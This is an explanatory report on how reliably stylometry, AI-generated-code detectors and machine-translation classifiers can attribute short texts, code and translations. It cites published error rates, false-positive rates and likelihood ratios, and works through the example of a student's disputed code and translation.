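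### How much text a comparison needs

Maciej Eder's work on sample size, which Mikros cites as practical guidance on minimum lengths, dates from 2013. The 2026 studies give error measures for shorter and more varied texts. In Nini and colleagues' tests of LambdaG, half the cases in each collection paired a disputed text with its true author:

| Kind of text | Average tokens in disputed text | Test cases | Correct | Cllr |
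|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 167 | 480 | 76.5% | 0.73 |
| Travel reviews | 252 | 480 | 76.0% | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 366 | 1,600 | 79.6% | 0.65 |
| Chat logs | 754 | 312 | 95.5% | 0.25 |
| Work emails | 882 | 96 | 90.6% | 0.43 |
| News articles | 942 | 2,662 | 70.5% | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 2,492 | 280 | 78.2% | 0.89 |

Length matters less here than how freely the writer can vary the wording. The academic papers are about fifteen times as long as the restaurant reviews, yet their ratios carry less information. The chat logs, the least formal texts in the set, did best. Nini and colleagues attribute the poor result for academic prose to its lack of variation, and suspect that the limit may be inherent to authorship verification. Editors also revise news copy, which may obscure the reporters' habits.

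Barlow and colleagues tested text messages by 46 people, using between 100 and 500 tokens on each side of the comparison. Results were good from about 200 tokens on each side, but the Cllr rose above 0.9 with only 100 tokens of known writing. On tweets by 60 people, the two corrections kept the Cllr at or below 0.39 even with only 500 tokens of known writing.

To reach 200 tokens of text messages, Barlow and colleagues pooled messages that certainly came from the same phone user, so their tests resemble a case in which an investigator holds a whole conversation. Attributing a single disputed message or notice is much harder.

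Ghatpande and colleagues worked with a larger population, 2,287 Japanese bloggers with two posts each, and cut every post to about 1,000 characters. Function words alone gave a Cllr of 0.63, and pairs of adjacent characters gave 0.47. The best combination, which included two neural networks, reached 0.325. Its equal error rate was 9.3%, meaning that at a single threshold it rejected 9.3% of same-author pairs and accepted 9.3% of different-author pairs. For one pair of posts, it produced a likelihood ratio of about 10^28. They call this implausibly large, since it exceeds what DNA evidence usually yields, and treat it as a sign that the system is unstable.

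Dana's notice is less than a fifth as long as the shortest disputed texts in any of these tests, and its register allows a writer even less freedom than academic prose does. An examiner who gave a likelihood ratio for the notice would have no error rate to report with it.

### Comparing code

Researchers identify programmers by the same procedure, using different features. In 2015 Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested it on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming competition. They drew their main features from each program's syntax tree, the diagram of nested statements and expressions that a compiler builds when it reads code. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives their main results as 94% accuracy among 1,600 programmers and 98% among 250.

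Competition code flatters the method. Contestants work alone and write complete programs from scratch, with no house style and nobody to edit them afterwards. Many also paste the same personal template of shortcuts into every entry, which comes close to signing it. The entries averaged 70 lines. (The contest does have one advantage for researchers, because everyone solves the same problems and a classifier can't recognise authors by their subject.)

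Dauber and colleagues used much the same features on short fragments from shared projects, and their classifier identified the right author from a single fragment only about 70% of the time. In a set of 15 programmers, it got 43% of the one-line fragments wrong. Most of its mistakes came from trivial code with very little structure per line. Dana's function would have been among the longer fragments in that set, where only about 8% had ten lines or more, but a standard date check has little distinctive structure.

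When the classifier gave its chosen author a probability of at least 50%, it was right about 95% of the time. Dauber and colleagues hoped that low confidence would also identify fragments by people outside the list. In a first experiment, no outsider's fragment scored above 23%. After further experiments with other groups of programmers, they concluded that this clean separation was peculiar to the first group, so an examiner can't use 23% as a general threshold.

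Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a neural network to judge whether the same person made two code changes, a task called verification, instead of choosing an author from a list of candidates. They used 398,505 changes to the Linux kernel by 4,474 developers, training the network on some of the developers and testing it on 672 others. The AUROC was 0.907 from the code alone and 0.931 from the messages, a sentence or two long, that developers write to describe their changes. The advantage of the messages was largest for changes under 1,000 characters, and a twelve-line function is usually well below that.

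Choi and colleagues skipped the training altogether and simply asked chatbots. They gave each model 200 pairs of C++ competition programs, half of them by one author, and asked whether the same person had written both. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each reached a Matthews correlation of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The matching figures hide different habits:

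| Model | Same-author pairs judged "same" | Different-author pairs judged "same" | Ratio for a "same" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 of 100 | 2 of 100 | about 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 of 100 | 10 of 100 | about 9 |

With 100 pairs of each kind, the 2 could easily have been 5, which would cut GPT-4o's ratio to 16. The models may also have seen the competition entries in training, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

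For larger groups, the researchers collected recent code from GitHub, where programmers share projects, and ran a tournament. The model picked the closest match from each batch of twelve authors, and the winners went on to the next round. With one sample file per author, GPT-4o identified the right person 66% of the time among 500 C++ programmers and 68.7% among 686 Java programmers. Gemini reached 65% and 50%. These rates are high for so little reference material, but the files were 17 to 300 lines long and came from projects with a single contributor. If an author's two files came from the same project, shared libraries and subject matter would also have helped.

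The tournament always names one of the candidates, as does any method that must choose from a closed list. In a separate test on Java, Choi and colleagues allowed the models to answer that none of the candidates had written the code. Given one sample from each of three candidates, none of whom was the true author, GPT-4o still named one of them in 86 of 100 cases, and Gemini in 33. For a group the size of Dana's, allowing the answer "none of these" would do little to prevent a false attribution.

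### What formatting tools and house style leave behind

Many teams run a formatter, a program that rewrites code into a uniform layout. Black, the usual one for Python, resets spacing, line breaks and quotation marks, so these reveal nothing about Dana once anyone in her group has run it. Black doesn't change the names she chose, the wording of her comments, the order of her checks or the way she handles bad input. It also leaves the syntax tree almost unchanged, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that the tree revealed more about an author than the individual words in the code.

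House style may dictate more than a formatter does, including how programmers form names, when they comment and which library they call. Some identifying traits still survive it, since Ravich and Fire could link changes by the same developer in the Linux kernel, which has a detailed style guide. Part of that link may be subject matter, because kernel developers tend to stay in one area. To limit this, Ravich and Fire added a training option that compares developers working on the same part of the kernel.

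Deeper rewriting removes much more of the evidence of authorship. Choi and colleagues applied two published tools to programs, each of which changes an author's coding style without changing what the program does. With its simplest instructions, GPT-4o had wrongly judged 16 of 100 same-author pairs to be by different authors. That number rose to 68 after one program in each pair went through the first tool, and to 69 after the second. Gemini's errors rose from 33 to 83 and 87. The tools were much worse at making one person's code pass for another's, as GPT-4o accepted only 12 or 13 of 100 such forgeries.

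### Why a mismatch does not point to a machine

If the examiner compares Dana's function with her earlier code and the result is "different author", the instructor can't conclude from this test that a chatbot wrote the function. The test's calibration pairs all come from people, so its ratio weighs the possibility that Dana wrote the function against the possibility that another person like them did.

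A "different author" verdict does not rule out Dana either. LambdaG rejected the true author in 52 of the 240 same-author cases built from hotel and restaurant reviews, or 22%. GPT-4o, at its best, wrongly judged 21 of 100 same-author pairs of competition programs to be by different people. Ghatpande and colleagues' best system gave two posts by the same Japanese blogger a ratio of about 250 to 1 in favour of different authors.

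There are ordinary reasons for a person's work to look unlike their work:

- **A change of register.** Dana's earlier code may be quick scripts for herself, while the form needed documented code with careful error handling. Ghatpande and colleagues expect such mismatches in any real casework, as when an examiner has to compare an email with social media posts, and warn that they make the results worse.
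- **An editor.** A partner may have renamed her variables to fit the rest of the project, or a reviewer may have smoothed her translation.
- **Another human source.** The function may still be a partner's work or a forum post. Dauber and colleagues note that copied code also gets into the known samples, because a project's history credits it to whoever pasted it in.

A mismatch with a student's known work adds little evidence that a chatbot wrote a disputed function. Suppose that, of 1,000 disputed functions, the named student wrote 700, a partner wrote 100, the student copied 100 from a forum, and a chatbot wrote 100. At GPT-4o's best error rates, and assuming it classifies a chatbot's code as it would a stranger's, it would return "different author" for 147 of the student's own functions and 98 in each of the other groups, 441 in all. The chatbot wrote 22% of those 441 and the student wrote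 33%, so the student is still the most likely author after a mismatch. The chatbot, the partner and the forum remain equally likely because the test doesn't distinguish between them.

A mismatch can still be a good reason to look more closely. In March 2021, human attackers added a backdoor to the source code of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, by submitting two changes under the names of trusted maintainers. Ravich and Fire later ranked 26,680 PHP changes by how unusual each was for its supposed author, and both forgeries came in the top 1.03%. A reviewer working down the list would have found both after reading at most about 275 changes, nearly all of them genuine.

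Inferring from a match that the named person wrote the text is no safer, because both people and models can imitate a writer's style. Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie, had noticed her fondness for semicolons and used even more of them than she did. Barlow and colleagues cite the case because a method that counts every semicolon as fresh evidence would treat his exaggeration as stronger evidence that Debbie wrote the messages. Mikros describes studies in which GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors remained distinguishable from the originals, but also one on Japanese texts in which a newer model came closer to human writing than GPT-4o had. A model that completes code inside Dana's own file can imitate her more easily because it has her code as input.

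For this kind of comparison to help show whether a machine wrote the code, an examiner has to include machine-written samples. The examiner gives the assignment to several chatbots, collects their functions, and checks whether the disputed one is closer to theirs, to Dana's supervised work or to her partners'. If all of them wrote nearly the same date check, no scoring method will tell them apart.

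## Testing whether code was written by a model

An instructor can compare Dana's function with a few chatbots' answers by hand. Researchers have built detectors that do this with hundreds of thousands of samples and then classify new code. These detectors do very well on code that resembles the samples, but many do worse than chance on other code, and their errors often involve flagging human work as a model's.

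### What each kind of detector measures

Most detectors are trained classifiers. The developer usually starts with a code encoder such as CodeBERT, a neural network of 125 million parameters that has already learned general patterns from a large collection of programs. The encoder turns code into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns those numbers into a probability that a machine wrote it. The developer then trains the network on samples of known origin. The detector labels code as machine-written if the probability is above a cut-off, normally 50%.

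The network is not told what to look for, so it uses any difference between the two groups, including accidents of data collection. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that about 5,000 of 500,000 training samples contained a line with only the name of the programming language. Chatbots wrap code in formatting that begins with this name, and the collectors had not removed all of it. A stray line reading "python" crashes a Python program, so a student who ran the code would have deleted it.

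Length is another accidental difference between the machine and human samples. In *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Ispas and Nisioi (2026) report that the machine samples in the same set average 1,053 characters and the human samples 600. Python makes up 91.5% of the set, and in C++ and Java the human samples are longer. A classifier that learns from Python that long code comes from machines will therefore make mistakes on Java. A new programming language, kind of software or model can remove the pattern that a trained classifier depends on.

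Other detectors measure hand-picked features, as researchers do when they identify human programmers. Yotkova and colleagues tried about 30, including statements per line and the complexity of each function. They kept two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in those comments. These features pick up models' habit of explaining their code in comments such as "checks the input" or "returns the result". Students can remove this signal by deleting the comments, and honest students will produce it if their course requires a comment on every step.

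Names are more durable evidence, since a formatter doesn't change them. Orel and colleagues examined which strings of characters their simplest word-counting classifier relied on. Names such as "answer", "output", "result" and "index" pointed to a machine, while "li", "nums", "cur" and "a1" pointed to a person. The second group is typical of programming contests, where people type under time pressure. Programming teachers usually ask for names like those in the first group.

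Probability-based detectors need no training samples. The best known, Fast-DetectGPT, which Guangsheng Bao and colleagues published in 2024, runs the code through an open language model and checks whether the writer chose the tokens that the model would have favoured. Suppose that at some point the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Their log-probabilities in bits are −1, −2 and −2, so the average for text that the model wrote itself is −1.5. A writer who picks the likeliest token lands half a bit above that average, and a writer who picks either of the others lands half a bit below. The detector adds up the differences and scales them:

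score = Σ (log-probability of the token used − expected log-probability) / √(Σ variance)

With four such choices, all in the model's favour, the score is 2, and with sixteen it is 4. Tokens that the syntax forces add nothing to the score. The score also doesn't depend on why a writer made the likely choice, so a person who writes the standard date check gets a high score because they pick the likeliest token almost everywhere.

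The last option is to ask a language model to classify the code. Orel and colleagues gave code to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, and told them to reply with one word, "Human" or "AI". They then tried a longer prompt that listed signs of each. The signs of AI included tidy imports, checks for every unusual input and the consistent layout that formatters such as Black produce. The signs of a person included unfinished code, quick fixes and commented-out experiments. By these criteria, a student who follows the course's advice is more likely to be labeled AI than a careless one. The longer prompt improved Gemini's score and lowered Gemma's.

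### High scores on familiar code

Detection works when the code under test resembles the training samples. *CodeMirage*, a 2025 benchmark, contains 210,000 samples in ten programming languages, including code written by ten models. Orel and colleagues note that trained classifiers reach F1 scores above 0.80 on this benchmark, even on code from models left out of the training data, and they suspect it has become too easy.

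*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents DroidCollection, which is five times as large and covers 43 models. The DroidDetect classifiers trained on it also score highly on samples of the same kind, as do classifiers that other teams built with closely related data. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) tested one of these on 100,000 samples held back from a training set. The classifier wrongly flagged 199 of 47,695 human samples, or 0.4%, and missed 402 of 52,305 machine samples. Machine code was therefore about 240 times as likely to be flagged as human code. If that ratio held for coursework, a flag on Dana's function would be serious evidence that a model wrote it.

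Classifiers can also be good at identifying which model wrote a piece of code. The one by Bisztray and colleagues (2025), which Mikros describes, distinguished two GPT models with 97.56% accuracy, and similar work on JavaScript programs has also reported high accuracy. These results show that models leave distinctive traces in code despite their similar training data. But all of these classifiers choose from a closed list of known models, so they would attribute code from a newer model to one on the list.

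### Unfamiliar code

*AICD Bench* was designed to find out what happens outside these conditions. Orel and colleagues extended DroidCollection to about two million samples from 77 models in 11 families, adding newer models that reason before they answer. In the first of three tasks, detectors learn from 500,000 samples of contest-style code in Python, Java and C++, then classify a million samples as human or machine. Some of the test code is in new languages, and some of it is a new kind of code, taken from research and general-purpose software. The scores are averages over all the detectors:

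| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar kind, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind, new language | 0.21 |

Changing the kind of code hurt detection more than changing the programming language, and changing both was no worse than changing the kind alone. Orel and colleagues point to differences in convention. Research code often has long explanatory comments, while contest solutions have few or none, so a detector that has learned to associate comments with machine-written code will flag code that researchers wrote themselves.

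On the task as a whole, random guessing scored 0.457, and every trained detector did worse. A simple word-counting classifier was the best of them at 0.431, and the best neural network scored 0.341. Fast-DetectGPT came closest to guessing, at 0.450. Only the two Google models did better than guessing. Gemini with the longer prompt scored highest, at 0.62 on a 5% sample of the test.

Six of the nine non-neural detectors almost certainly labelled the entire test set as machine-made. A program that always answered "human" scored 0.438, which means that about 78% of the test samples were human-written. A program that always answered "machine" would then score 0.180, which is exactly what those six detectors scored.

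Those six also lower the averages in the table. Orel and colleagues trained standard classifiers in a standard way to see how hard the benchmark was, not to build the best possible detector. A team that prepares for unfamiliar code can do better.

### What preparation can achieve

The teams in SemEval-2026 Task 13, an ACL competition, trained on the same three languages and knew that the test would include others, along with new kinds of software. The organisers' baseline, a CodeBERT classifier, scored 0.305.

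| Detector | Team | Macro-F1 on familiar code | Macro-F1 on unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT encoder with a simple classifier | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Comment features plus a measure of cut-off code | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Berdichevsky and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters (official entry) | Berdichevsky and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.73 |
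| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Berdichevsky and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.789 |

A detector's score on familiar code doesn't reliably predict its score on other code. Three of these detectors scored about 0.99 on familiar code and between 0.45 and 0.79 on the rest. (The 0.25 comes from an early test sample of 1,000 pieces of code.) The comment features gave mediocre scores that held up on other code, presumably because models tend to explain their code in comments whatever the programming language.

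Berdichevsky and colleagues got their best results by training less. They discarded most of the Python samples so that each language counted equally, went through the data only once and updated the model in small steps. Longer training raised scores on familiar code but lowered them on unfamiliar code. The researchers think larger models did better because those models retained more of their general knowledge from before this training.

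The choice of cut-off mattered as much as the choice of model. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) reports a score of 0.48 with the usual cut-off of 50%. When code counted as machine-made only if the classifier gave it a 100% probability, the same classifier scored 0.698 and came tenth of 81 on the unofficial leaderboard. At that cut-off, a function rated 98% likely to be machine-made counts as human-written.

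Ispas and Nisioi, who came sixth with a score of 0.737, set a separate cut-off for each language, partly by using training samples that a simple classifier had misclassified. Their error rates still varied by language. On a labelled part of the test data, their CodeBERT classifier misclassified 14% of the C++ and Java samples and 20% of the JavaScript samples. Another of their classifiers misclassified 38% of the JavaScript samples.

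Chauhan and Nur's 0.845 is higher than any of these figures, but it is hard to rely on. The precision and recall they report for each class imply a test set split evenly between human and machine code, while their overall accuracy implies a set with about three quarters machine code.

Even a score of 0.789 is far too low for a misconduct case. On a test with equal numbers of human and machine samples, a detector that misclassified 21% of each would get the same score, and its flags would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.

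### Which way the errors run

A score of 0.789 does not show how many of the mistakes were false accusations. In the first *AICD Bench* task, some human samples were misjudged by every detector, but no machine sample was. Orel and colleagues conclude that detectors recognise machine code well and have trouble with the variety of human code. The second claim is well supported. They read the human samples that every detector misjudged and found none of the supposed marks of AI, such as verbose comments or unusual names. One was a six-line contest program that reads a contest's name and a number and prints "yes" or "no".

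The first half is weaker than it looks. If six of the detectors labelled everything machine-made, no machine sample could have been misclassified by all of them, however badly the others did. The result shows that these detectors tend to label code as machine-made, not that they are good at identifying machine-written code.

The same lean appears in the competition. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on contest code. On unfamiliar test data, it caught 88% of the machine-written samples, but its precision was 0.22, so people had written 78% of the samples it flagged.

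Language models that give an opinion without special training can lean the other way. Berdichevsky and colleagues asked four models from the Qwen family about the 100,000 samples on which their trained classifier did so well:

| Model asked | Machine code flagged | Human code flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 3.5% | 0.4% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 24.2% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
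| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 63.8% | 29.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 39.7% | 32.5% | 1.2 |

The most cautious model almost never labeled human code as machine-written, but it missed 96.5% of the machine code. The most balanced one wrongly flagged 29% of the human samples. An instructor who pastes a function into a chatbot and asks whether an AI wrote it gets an answer that depends heavily on the chatbot.

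Classifiers also err towards "human" when they have to name the family of models that wrote the code. In the second *AICD Bench* task, the best classifier labelled almost no human code as machine-made, but it labelled 20% of the code from IBM's Granite models and 19% of the code from Meta's Llama models as human. The mix of labels probably explains much of this, because human code is the largest class in that task and an unsure classifier does best by choosing the most common label. The direction of a detector's errors depends on the tool, its training samples and its cut-off, so an examiner can't assume it and needs measurements for the kind of code in dispute.

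### Naming the model

Identifying the family of models that wrote the code is harder still. The best classifier in the second task, ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.33 over the 12 classes. Random guessing scores about 0.06, so the classifier learned something, but not enough to support an accusation that depends on a particular product. The detectors' average score was 0.15 on code from models seen in training and 0.05 on code from other models in the same families, which can differ a great deal from one another. Different families can also look alike, and ModernBERT attributed more than half of the code by Google's Gemini models to Gemma, Google's family of open models.

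The competition had a similar task with ten families. Ispas and Nisioi scored 0.422 and came seventh of 34, and Skurla and colleagues scored 0.396. All four of Ispas and Nisioi's classifiers confused the same five classes with one another. One family was the hardest for every classifier to recognise, even though it had more training samples than several others.

The benchmarks' lists of models are also out of date. *AICD Bench* has no code from Anthropic's Claude models, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-4o and its smaller version, both from 2024. The marks of machine-written code depend partly on which company made the model. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human code with code from several models and found that Claude's code lacks the compressed structure of the other models' code. Its mix of defects also resembled the mix in human code. A detector trained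 on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen may therefore miss Claude's code, and a student in late 2026 is likely to use a model that none of these benchmarks includes.

### Code by a person and a model together

Dana may have written part of the function and had a model write or repair the rest. The third *AICD Bench* task has separate labels for human, machine and hybrid code, and for adversarial code, which a model wrote to pass as human. ModernBERT did best again, with a macro-F1 of 0.62. It labelled 78.1% of the machine code as machine-made, but also 58.1% of the hybrids and 7.4% of the human code. A "machine" label was about ten times as likely for fully machine-made code as for human code, but only 1.3 times as likely as for a hybrid. The label therefore barely helps an instructor decide whether Dana had a model write the whole function or only asked it for corrections.

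Part of this confusion comes from how Orel and colleagues define a hybrid. Many of their examples are human programs that a Llama model rewrote from start to finish, so it is fair to call their wording machine-made. A program is a very different sort of hybrid when someone types ten lines and accepts a model's suggestion for the other two.

ModernBERT also gave 23% of the human samples a label that implies a model was involved, most often "hybrid". That figure averages over sources that were in the training data and sources that were not. The neural detectors scored above 0.71 on the first group and below 0.25 on the second. In the competition's version of this task, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686 and came fifth of 32. Their classifier also did worst on hybrids, which it mostly confused with machine code.

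Finding the machine-written lines inside a file is a separate problem, and the one that matters to a company auditing its own programs. Patterson and colleagues built *HybridCodeAuthorship* to test how well detectors do this. Detectors scored 0.48 out of 1 on single lines and 0.56 on larger chunks, so they do not reliably identify which lines a model wrote.

Deliberate rewriting lowers detection further.

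### Dana's twelve lines

The function is in Python, the most common language in detectors' training data. But it checks a date on a web form, and the classifiers in *AICD Bench* and the competition were trained mostly on contest solutions. *AICD Bench* reports its worst results for this combination of a familiar language and a new kind of code, with an average score of 0.20.

Its length is a further problem. The median sample in *AICD Bench* is nearly 40 lines long. The six-line minimum would exclude a four-line helper function from the same project, and a configuration file would be excluded because the benchmark's nine languages are all programming languages. The results therefore include no error rate for such code. Chauhan and Nur measured the effect of length on familiar code by limiting how much of each sample their classifier could read. It misjudged 0.7% of the samples at 512 tokens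 and 5.3% at 64 tokens. Twelve lines of Python come to roughly 100 tokens, so length alone may multiply the errors several times, even before counting errors caused by the unfamiliar kind of code.

Several innocent features of the function also make detectors more likely to label it machine-written. The form needed documented code with careful handling of bad input, so Dana wrote comments with verbs in them and checked for empty strings. She may have named a variable "result", as her lecturer would have advised, and the code formatter Black may have tidied the layout. These features are normal in a good student's code, but each is a sign that at least one detector associates with AI.

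The instructor can measure how reliable a flag on this function is, which a published score can't establish, by testing the detector on the answers from before 2022 and on new answers from the chatbots that students use now. It is best to choose the cut-off using half of the samples and count the errors on the other half, because Skurla and colleagues' results show how much the choice of cut-off can change the score.

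Suppose the second half contains 150 old answers and 100 chatbot answers. If the detector flags 3 of the old answers and 60 of the chatbot answers, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. With only three false alarms, though, the true ratio could easily be half that. If the detector flags 45 old answers and 80 chatbot answers, the ratio is about 2.7, and the instructor should ignore the tool. The second result is more likely if most students and most chatbots write the standard version. Even a ratio of 30 would only help the instructor decide whether Dana worked alone or a chatbot wrote the whole function. To cover the possibility that a model repaired one line of her code, the instructor would have to have a model repair some old answers and run those through the detector as well.

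## Testing whether a translation is machine-made

Dana had less freedom in translating the notice than in writing her function, because the Spanish fixed the content and order. Suppose the notice reads "Puede cancelar su inscripción en cualquier momento. Eliminaremos sus datos en un plazo de treinta días." Her main remaining choice would be how closely to follow the Spanish wording. A very literal translator would end with "in a period of thirty days", and a freer one with "within thirty days".

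Human and machine translations differ only slightly in how literal they are. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared professional translations of 960 English passages into 54 languages with the output of eight systems. It scored each translation from 0 (free) to 1 (literal), using measures such as how many of its words line up with words in the source. Human translations averaged 0.582. Two older translation programs and Alibaba's Qwen models scored between 0.61 and 0.62, and the larger of two Gemma 4 models from Google scored 0.594. The gap also depends on how people use a system. When asked for up to five successive versions, each meant to improve on the last, the Gemma models produced fifth versions that were freer than the human translations.

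These are averages over tens of thousands of translations, so they can't settle where two sentences came from.

### Translationese

Translated text contains traces of the translation process, which linguists call translationese. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*. Some traces appear whatever the source language, because translators tend to simplify and to spell out what the original left implicit. Others, called interference, are patterns carried over from the source language, such as its word order. Researchers measure both by counting function words and short sequences of word classes, and by checking how varied the vocabulary is.

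Human and machine translations both carry these traces, since both are made from a source text. Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier to separate original English speeches in the European Parliament from human translations, and it was right 99.4% of the time on passages of about 2,000 tokens. Although it was not trained on any machine translations, it labelled 90% of Google Translate's passages as translated, and about 93% of those by the language models Gemini and Llama. The rates were lower on a more carefully filtered set of speeches, where a German classifier flagged 76% of Gemini's translations and 61% of Llama's. Conversely, in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019), classifiers trained only on machine translations separated human translations from original writing with an F1 of 0.81 in French and 0.85 in German.

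Signs of translation in Dana's notice would therefore show only that it is a translation, which nobody disputes. An examiner who compares the notice with English that people wrote from scratch will probably find such signs and may mistake them for signs of machine translation.

Human readers also misjudge whether a translation is machine-made. The reader study *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) asked people whether a person or a machine had translated a passage of fiction. They were right in 34 of 60 cases, no better than chance. After reading both versions, they were wrong in 8 of the 20 cases where they felt very or extremely confident. One reader mistook a human translation for a machine's because it kept the French sentence structure. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers decided that the version they liked better was the human one.

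### Recognising the translator

An examiner could instead look for Dana's habits in the notice, using the methods for comparing a text with a person's known work. *Strange bedfellows* recounts that the linguist Mona Baker asked whether a translator's preferred constructions are independent of the original author's style.

The original author's style and the translator's style are hard to separate in practice. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites Jan Rybicki's finding that Delta, a distance score based on frequent words, usually identifies the author of the original rather than the translator. In *Translation and Delta Revisited*, Delta attributed Polish translations of Jane Austen to her in 9 out of 9 cases, but it never matched more than 5 of 11 texts to the right translator. When another program was given an Austen translation, its closest match was nearly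 always another Austen translation, even one by a different translator, rather than the same translator's work on another author.

There are two likely reasons. First, the source determines the subject, the characters and much of the sentence structure, and so affects even the most common words. For example, a story told in the first person needs many first-person pronouns in any language. Second, translators try to sound like the author. *Chasing the Ghosts of Ibsen* (2015) describes translation as an intended imitation of an author's style in another language. A translator who does this well suppresses their own habits.

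Translators are easier to recognise when they have all translated the same author, and *The Stylometry of Collaborative Translation* calls this the only case with any hope of success. For Dana's notice, the known samples would have to be her translations of other notices from the same Spanish organisation, alongside her classmates' translations of the same notices. With samples from elsewhere, a match or mismatch might reflect who wrote the Spanish rather than who translated it.

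In a later study that the survey also cites, Rybicki found that machine and human translations of the same work grouped together, except for stylistically complex authors. The distribution of sentence lengths distinguished the two better than vocabulary did. That doesn't help here, because the translation is two sentences of eight words each, which follow the two sentences in Spanish.

### Seven systems, three kinds of text

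The most direct evidence on short translations comes from the November 2026 study by Yemanberhan and colleagues. They trained two classifiers, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on European Union legislation. For the English classifiers, they combined 60,000 sentences by professional translators with 60,000 translations by four open models. They gave the classifiers only the translations, not the source text.

The English tests covered legislation, medical training material from the World Health Organization and everyday conversational text, with 600 human-translated sentences of each. Seven systems translated the same sources. Four had translations in the training data, and the other three, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were new to the classifiers. The researchers tested single sentences and chunks of up to 300 tokens, made by joining consecutive sentences, usually two to five.

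| English text | Classifier | Balanced accuracy: sentences | Balanced accuracy: chunks | Human sentences flagged | Human chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative | mDeBERTa | 0.66 | 0.80 | 40% | 29% |
| Legislative | XLM-R | 0.71 | 0.66 | 40% | 26% |
| Medical | mDeBERTa | 0.52 | 0.74 | 63% | 33% |
| Medical | XLM-R | 0.51 | 0.86 | 67% | 25% |
| Conversational | mDeBERTa | 0.58 | 0.76 | 60% | 19% |
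| Conversational | XLM-R | 0.54 | 0.80 | 64% | 36% |

Longer inputs helped in every case except XLM-R on legislative text, where it detected 83% of the machine translations when given single sentences but 58% when given chunks.

The last two columns matter most to an accused person, and they come from an appendix. The study's main tables don't include the false positive rates, but a reader can derive them. Since balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls:

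human recall = 2 × balanced accuracy − machine recall

On medical sentences, mDeBERTa caught 73% of the translations by the four familiar systems and 63% of those by the three new ones. The average over all seven systems is (4 × 0.73 + 3 × 0.63) / 7, or about 0.69. Since balanced accuracy was 0.52, human recall was about 0.35, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 65% of the human sentences. The appendix gives a human recall of 0.367, or 63% wrongly flagged. The figures differ slightly because the two recalls in the appendix average 0.5275, while the main table gives 0.52. For XLM-R, both methods give 67% wrongly flagged.

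This classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to chance. It flagged 69% of the machine sentences but also nearly two thirds of the professional translators' sentences, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. On chunks, the ratios for English run from 2.2 to 3.9. That is some evidence, but the classifiers still wrongly flagged between 19% and 36% of the human chunks.

### Systems the classifier has not met

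The three commercial systems were harder to detect in every high-resource test. XLM-R's recall fell from 88% on familiar systems to 77% on new ones for English legislative sentences, and from 99% to 93% for medical chunks. Yemanberhan and colleagues conclude that the better results on legislation partly reflect recognition of the four training systems. The highest scores in the study, up to 0.97 on Afrikaans chunks, come from tests that included no unfamiliar systems.

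Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023), in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, found the same weakness when they tested a classifier across two popular services. Trained on Google's German-to-English translations, it was right 65.6% of the time on new Google translations and 57.4% of the time on DeepL's. Someone who translated a notice in late 2026 probably used a newer system than any in either study.

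Prompted chatbots make the opposite error. Without examples, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 14% to 30% of the machine translations into English, because they usually took fluent text for human work. Their flags were also poor evidence of machine translation. On legislative sentences, Gemini flagged 32% of the human translations but only 16% of the machine ones. The chatbots caught 56% to 60% of the machine translations into Spanish, but only about 35% when the prompt included six labelled examples.

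### When better translations are harder to catch

Yemanberhan and colleagues also scored each machine translation with COMET, a program that estimates quality by comparing a translation with the source and a human version. They then sorted the translations into three quality bands and counted how many each detector caught in each band. The prompted models in this table were given the six examples.

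| Detector | Low quality | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted chatbots | 45–46% | 24–25% | 15–17% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| mDeBERTa, chunks | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, chunks | 82% | 80% | 83% |

The chatbots seem to detect bad translation by its clumsy wording, so their recall falls as translation systems improve. Chunked mDeBERTa has some of the same weakness. The sentence classifiers' detection rates stay steady, but that isn't reassuring because they also flag a large share of human sentences.

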